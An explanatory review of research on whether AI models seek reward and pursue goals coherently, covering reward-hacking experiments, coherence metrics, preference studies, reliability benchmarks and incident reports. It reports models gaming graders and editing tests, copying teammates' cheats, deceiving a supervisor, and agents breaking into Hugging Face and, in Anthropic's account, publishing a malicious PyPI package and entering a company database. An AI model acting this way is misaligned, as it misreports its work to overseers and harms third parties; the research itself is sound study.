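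Even if they are right, the test cannot establish why a model follows its grader. A model that wants approval for its own sake and a schemer that wants to survive training would both do what they believe the grader rewards. A kludge could include a drive to satisfy graders in programming tasks but not elsewhere. The results are strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these models' choices, but much weaker evidence that reward was their ultimate goal. To distinguish a schemer from a model that wants approval for its own sake, researchers could teach copies of a model that high scores no longer affect whether developers keep or change it. A schemer would then have less reason to follow the grader, while an approval-seeking model would have as much reason as before.

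### Turner's reply and predictions

Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce agents that seek reward. When language models began to cheat on tests, some readers took this as a refutation. Turner replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. One is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. The other is specification gaming, or finding an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected answers to a set of tests directly into the code. Turner thinks almost all the cheating observed by then was specification gaming, which the original argument was not about.

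As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong and general desire for reward. But it doesn't show that Claude was indifferent to reward, because Claude may never have learned that changing the function would increase its reward, or other training may have discouraged tampering.

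Turner does concede that one argument against reward-seeking is weaker for language models. Reward-seeking seemed unlikely to become a system's main goal if it had to do so early in training, because the system would not yet know what reward is. Language models already know the concept from human text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. They may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs try to get reward, and apply it to themselves. Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

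To make the prediction testable, Turner specifies what would refute it. A published result would have to show a trained system that

- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and in diverse situations
- acquired this behaviour from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward
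- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

To refute a second prediction, about the cause of the behaviour, researchers would also have to show that the behaviour did not come from text about AI in the model's training data, for example by reproducing it in a model trained without such text.

Højmark and colleagues' results do not meet these conditions. They come closest to the second, because the o3 checkpoints came from a real training run and the documents demonstrated no behaviour. They fall short of the first because most of their tests offered no choice between reward and the task, since a program can do its job with either kind of quotation mark. The promise test did offer that choice when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint refrained from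 breaking its promise in 91 per cent of those runs, but the early checkpoint also refrained in 76 per cent, and a model might keep a promise because it values honesty. In separate tests where the prompt gave information about the grader, o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in about 40 per cent of runs, well below Turner's threshold.

These cases most clearly fail to meet the third condition. Writing code in a grader's favourite style is not an attempt to influence the reward signal, and the model that broke its promise deceived a supervisor, not the grader. Redwood Research's models are harder to classify because they edited the tests that determined their reward. This is specification gaming if the test files count as part of the task, and tampering if they count as part of the reward process. Either way, nobody has shown that these models would sacrifice task completion to get reward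 across diverse situations.

The prediction therefore stands, but it is narrower than the dispute between the first two views. Turner notes that an agent might seek reward without tampering, by choosing ordinary actions because they earn the most reward, and that there was no experimental evidence on such cases. Højmark and colleagues provide some. A model could consult its beliefs about the grader before every decision and never touch the reward signal. That would be consistent with Turner's prediction, but the model would still be pursuing something other than what its developers intended. For judging which goals training produces, this behaviour matters at least as much as the rarer attempts to overwrite the reward.

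### Cheating that depends on the surroundings

Models have also shown an interest in graders outside experiments designed to detect it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, so it cannot establish whether reinforcement learning produced a general desire for high scores.

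Agents may also cheat more often after seeing other agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

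The models' weights stayed the same, so further training caused none of this difference. One explanation is that agents infer from an accepted cheat what the grader rewards. In one experiment, agents working alone received a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. They cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who lacked this sentence and had no earlier work to look at cheated in 4 of 68. A reward-seeker would respond this way, but so would an agent that took acceptance as permission, the explanation Vaid emphasises.

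Neither explanation covers all the results. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw these cheats still cheated, although they had good reason to expect rejection. Vaid notes that a teammate's cheat also supplies a working method, and language models readily copy solutions they have just seen. Some of the cheating may therefore be closer to imitation than to the pursuit of reward.

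The tendency also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem where no earlier work was shown, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the earlier conversation, which suggests a temporary change in behaviour more than a stable goal.

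Models behaved very differently in the same situation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may partly explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

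## Whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

An agent that cheats only after seeing a teammate cheat hardly has a stable goal. Sohl-Dickstein expects such inconsistency to get worse as systems become more capable, and calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. More capable systems might instead become more consistent.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking fellow scientists for their opinions. Four people listed 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

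Raters judged AI models to be far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, because greater intelligence persists in a lineage only if the animals use it to increase their fitness. But the comparison requires people to rank very different things on one scale. At least one rater put every organisation above every individual human because they didn't know how else to compare the two.

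The raters were also few, had similar backgrounds and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first criterion because it has only one task. A company that makes phones, maps and advertising software does worse on that criterion than it did when it had ten employees and one product, even if its departments never work against one another.

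Observers may also fail to recognise the aims of cleverer creatures. Sohl-Dickstein concedes that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, even though we understand fewer of their actions. The survey therefore measures how easily people can describe an entity's behaviour as pursuing one goal. This is weak evidence of how consistently the entity pursues the goals it has.

### Bias and variance

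Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and examined whether it failed in the same way each time. Their method splits the average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their own average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

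error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 0. Four models might score as follows:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Critics object that this measure doesn't match the ordinary meaning of incoherence. The model that always answers 2 might be a broken program that ignores the question, yet its errors count as perfectly coherent. The model that is never more than 0.1 from the target gets the worst possible ratio, although it does almost exactly what its developers want. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the ratio describes the kind of errors a model makes, not their size or frequency. If a model's failures all lead to the same wrong outcome, it may be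 pursuing a wrong goal, whereas scattered failures are more like accidents.

This is a good reason to measure the ratio, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point. A very capable system could pursue a goal very consistently and still have an error-incoherence of 1 if its few remaining errors were random. After the criticism, the researchers revised their paper and renamed the measure from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

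They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions about AI safety, and 500 real software problems, with unit tests to check the model's code. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

The coding measure has a simple interpretation. Suppose a model passes a certain unit test in a share q of its runs, and count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1, so

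error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², variance = q(1 − q)

and error-incoherence is equal to q. If the model passes the test in 90 per cent of runs, its error-incoherence on that test is 0.9. If it never passes, the figure is 0. Over many tests, the ratio is an average of q that gives more weight to the tests the model fails more often. A high ratio therefore means that many failures are on tests the model passes in other runs.

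### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took in all their main comparisons. o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on short coding tasks, but also the steepest rise as tasks got longer. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run, although the researchers picked this example for its high variance.

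Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the trend. To control for this, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

A critic replied that the questions themselves could still explain the difference. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, whereas a long one might support any of them. Answers with longer reasoning would then vary more, whichever model gave them.

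Another result in the paper casts doubt on whether the length of reasoning is itself the cause. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, improved performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made errors less consistent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. Perhaps a model reasons for longer in runs where it happens to be unsure, and its answers vary for the same reason.

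### The mixed effect of size

Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, on general-knowledge questions. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more consistent or even less so, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models gave a similar result, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions. A critic points out that larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of the five groups of questions, and thinks the paper's summary overemphasises the exceptions.

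The larger models were more accurate throughout. Error-incoherence can still rise if bias falls faster than variance. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error drops from 0.8 to 0.3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This model's answers now vary less from run to run, so calling it less consistent would be misleading.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

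In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues asked whether a network first learns the right goal or first learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the current position and b is the lowest point. The matrix A makes the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the descent harder. The researchers recorded 20,000 of the program's descents and used most of them to train small transformers (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to predict the next step from the current position.

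Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The researchers always used the network's most probable output, so the variance comes from the different starting points, not from random sampling. Larger networks ended closer to b on average and were less scattered, but bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps.

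A critic objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. This seems right, because every descent in the training data led towards b, so the networks, unlike the CoinRun agent, had no other goal to learn. A network that keeps stopping short on the same side of b has a large bias, but it isn't aiming for the place where it stops. The experiment does show that a network can imitate each step of an optimiser well and still drift off course over thousands of steps.

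The researchers accept that a flawed training objective would add its own bias. They expect this bias to dominate as models get better at what they are trained to do, but believe their own tasks were largely free of it. Reward-seeking that leads a model to exploit a faulty grader would be this kind of error, and could become more consistent as models improve.

### Whether stated preferences fit one ranking

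Coherence can also mean that a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in 23 language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of wording.

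They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the model's choices. The probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility one unit higher than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

These utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. More capable models also had more decisive preferences and fewer circular ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, compared with an expected 25 per cent if a coin toss decided every choice. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow.

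Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, put this conclusion to a harder test. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each, making ladders of seven steps. An invented example might run from a nature reserve that saves one species to a reserve that saves hundreds. If a model prefers the smaller reserve to a new concert hall, it should also prefer the larger one. The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the model's rate of choosing the ladder statement ever fell as the statement got stronger:

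p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average, 59.5 per cent of these sequences never fell. The models could nearly always tell which of two steps on the same ladder was better (97.3 per cent of the time), so the reversals don't come from a failure to understand the ladders. Consistency didn't rise steadily with size either. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle one did best, with or without reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
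|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning therefore raised the smallest model's score above that of the largest model without reasoning. But it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may make small models more coherent by training them to imitate larger ones, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

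A single different answer out of 20 can make an otherwise smoothly rising sequence fail the test, and most sequences did rise overall. But a completely flat sequence also passes, as when a model chooses the concert hall over every reserve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, and unusually flat results. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of sequences without a reversal but lowered the share with a statistically clear upward trend. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models that settle on one answer and disregard the degree.

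The two papers can both be right, because a model may rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond erratically when the outcomes change by degrees. Even for a fixed list, the absence of cycles doesn't prove a single ranking. If a model chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent, ordinary random noise around one ranking implies that it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If it chooses A over C only 60 per cent of the time, there is no cycle, but ordinary noise around one ranking can't explain its choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this kind in every model and dataset it examined. Mazeika and colleagues' formula could fit some such cases, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes.

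Results from other tests also depend on what the tests require. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models that chose between investment portfolios scored between 0.957 and 1 for transitivity. They did worst on the requirement that an extra option should not change the choice between the existing ones, which the roundworms also failed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the answers of each of seven models. These rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the models' other choices, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Consistent answers about imaginary outcomes are therefore weak evidence that a model will work consistently to bring those outcomes about.

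### Getting the same task right every time

Reliability, or succeeding at the same task every time, is a different kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions consist of four versions of each of 136 problems. The researchers sampled six answers to each question from each of 18 models, then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of a problem's four versions four times.

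The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 85.8 per cent of families on average. The following examples show how the measures differ:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
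| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of being right on each try, it would get all 16 tries at a question right only about 70 per cent of the time. It does so much more often because it nearly always fails the same few questions and nearly always gets the rest right. Its errors are therefore mostly what Hägele and colleagues call bias, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's errors vary much more from one try to the next. This agrees with their finding that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions.

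More reasoning also made models more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right in 35.3 per cent of families at low effort and 67.6 per cent at its highest setting. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are on easy questions. Individual human volunteers got 90.8 per cent of the problems right in their original versions.

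These results provide little evidence about how consistently models pursue goals. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and a model that miscounts mugs is still trying to count them. The exam also consists of single questions, while goal-directedness matters most over long tasks.

Progress is less clear for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of model development. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Plasticity is a mark of goal-directedness, so using several approaches does not in itself indicate a weak goal. It makes an agent less reliable only if some of the approaches fail.

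### Persistence within a single run

A model can also be persistent within a run without behaving the same way in every run. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was asked to retrieve a secret text from a target machine and told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

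In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and, when this failed, found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, which 15 systems installed. It used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

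This is highly goal-directed by the behavioural definition, because the model kept finding new ways around obstacles. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, meaning that the model kept trying to solve its task even when doing so could cause harm. In none of the incidents did the company find evidence that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task. The case is therefore evidence of how persistently a model can pursue a goal, but not of a lasting goal of its own.

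Another model in the assessment stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. This model would look inconsistent in a comparison between runs, even though it could pursue its task for hours within a single run.

Persistence can also compensate for unreliable steps. If an agent succeeds at a step only 60 per cent of the time, but notices its failures and can try again, it has about a 99 per cent chance of succeeding within five independent attempts. Variation between attempts helps, because an agent that repeats the same mistake gains nothing by trying again. Long tasks may therefore lead the same system to make scattered errors and pursue a goal persistently, provided its mistakes can be undone.

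The incidents don't show how common such persistence is, because Anthropic found them by searching a very large number of transcripts for serious cases. They also don't show that it increases with capability. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in a real system. Anthropic also found that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that models used to justify continuing. How far a model will go to complete a task therefore seems to depend on what its developers train it to do as well as on how capable it is.
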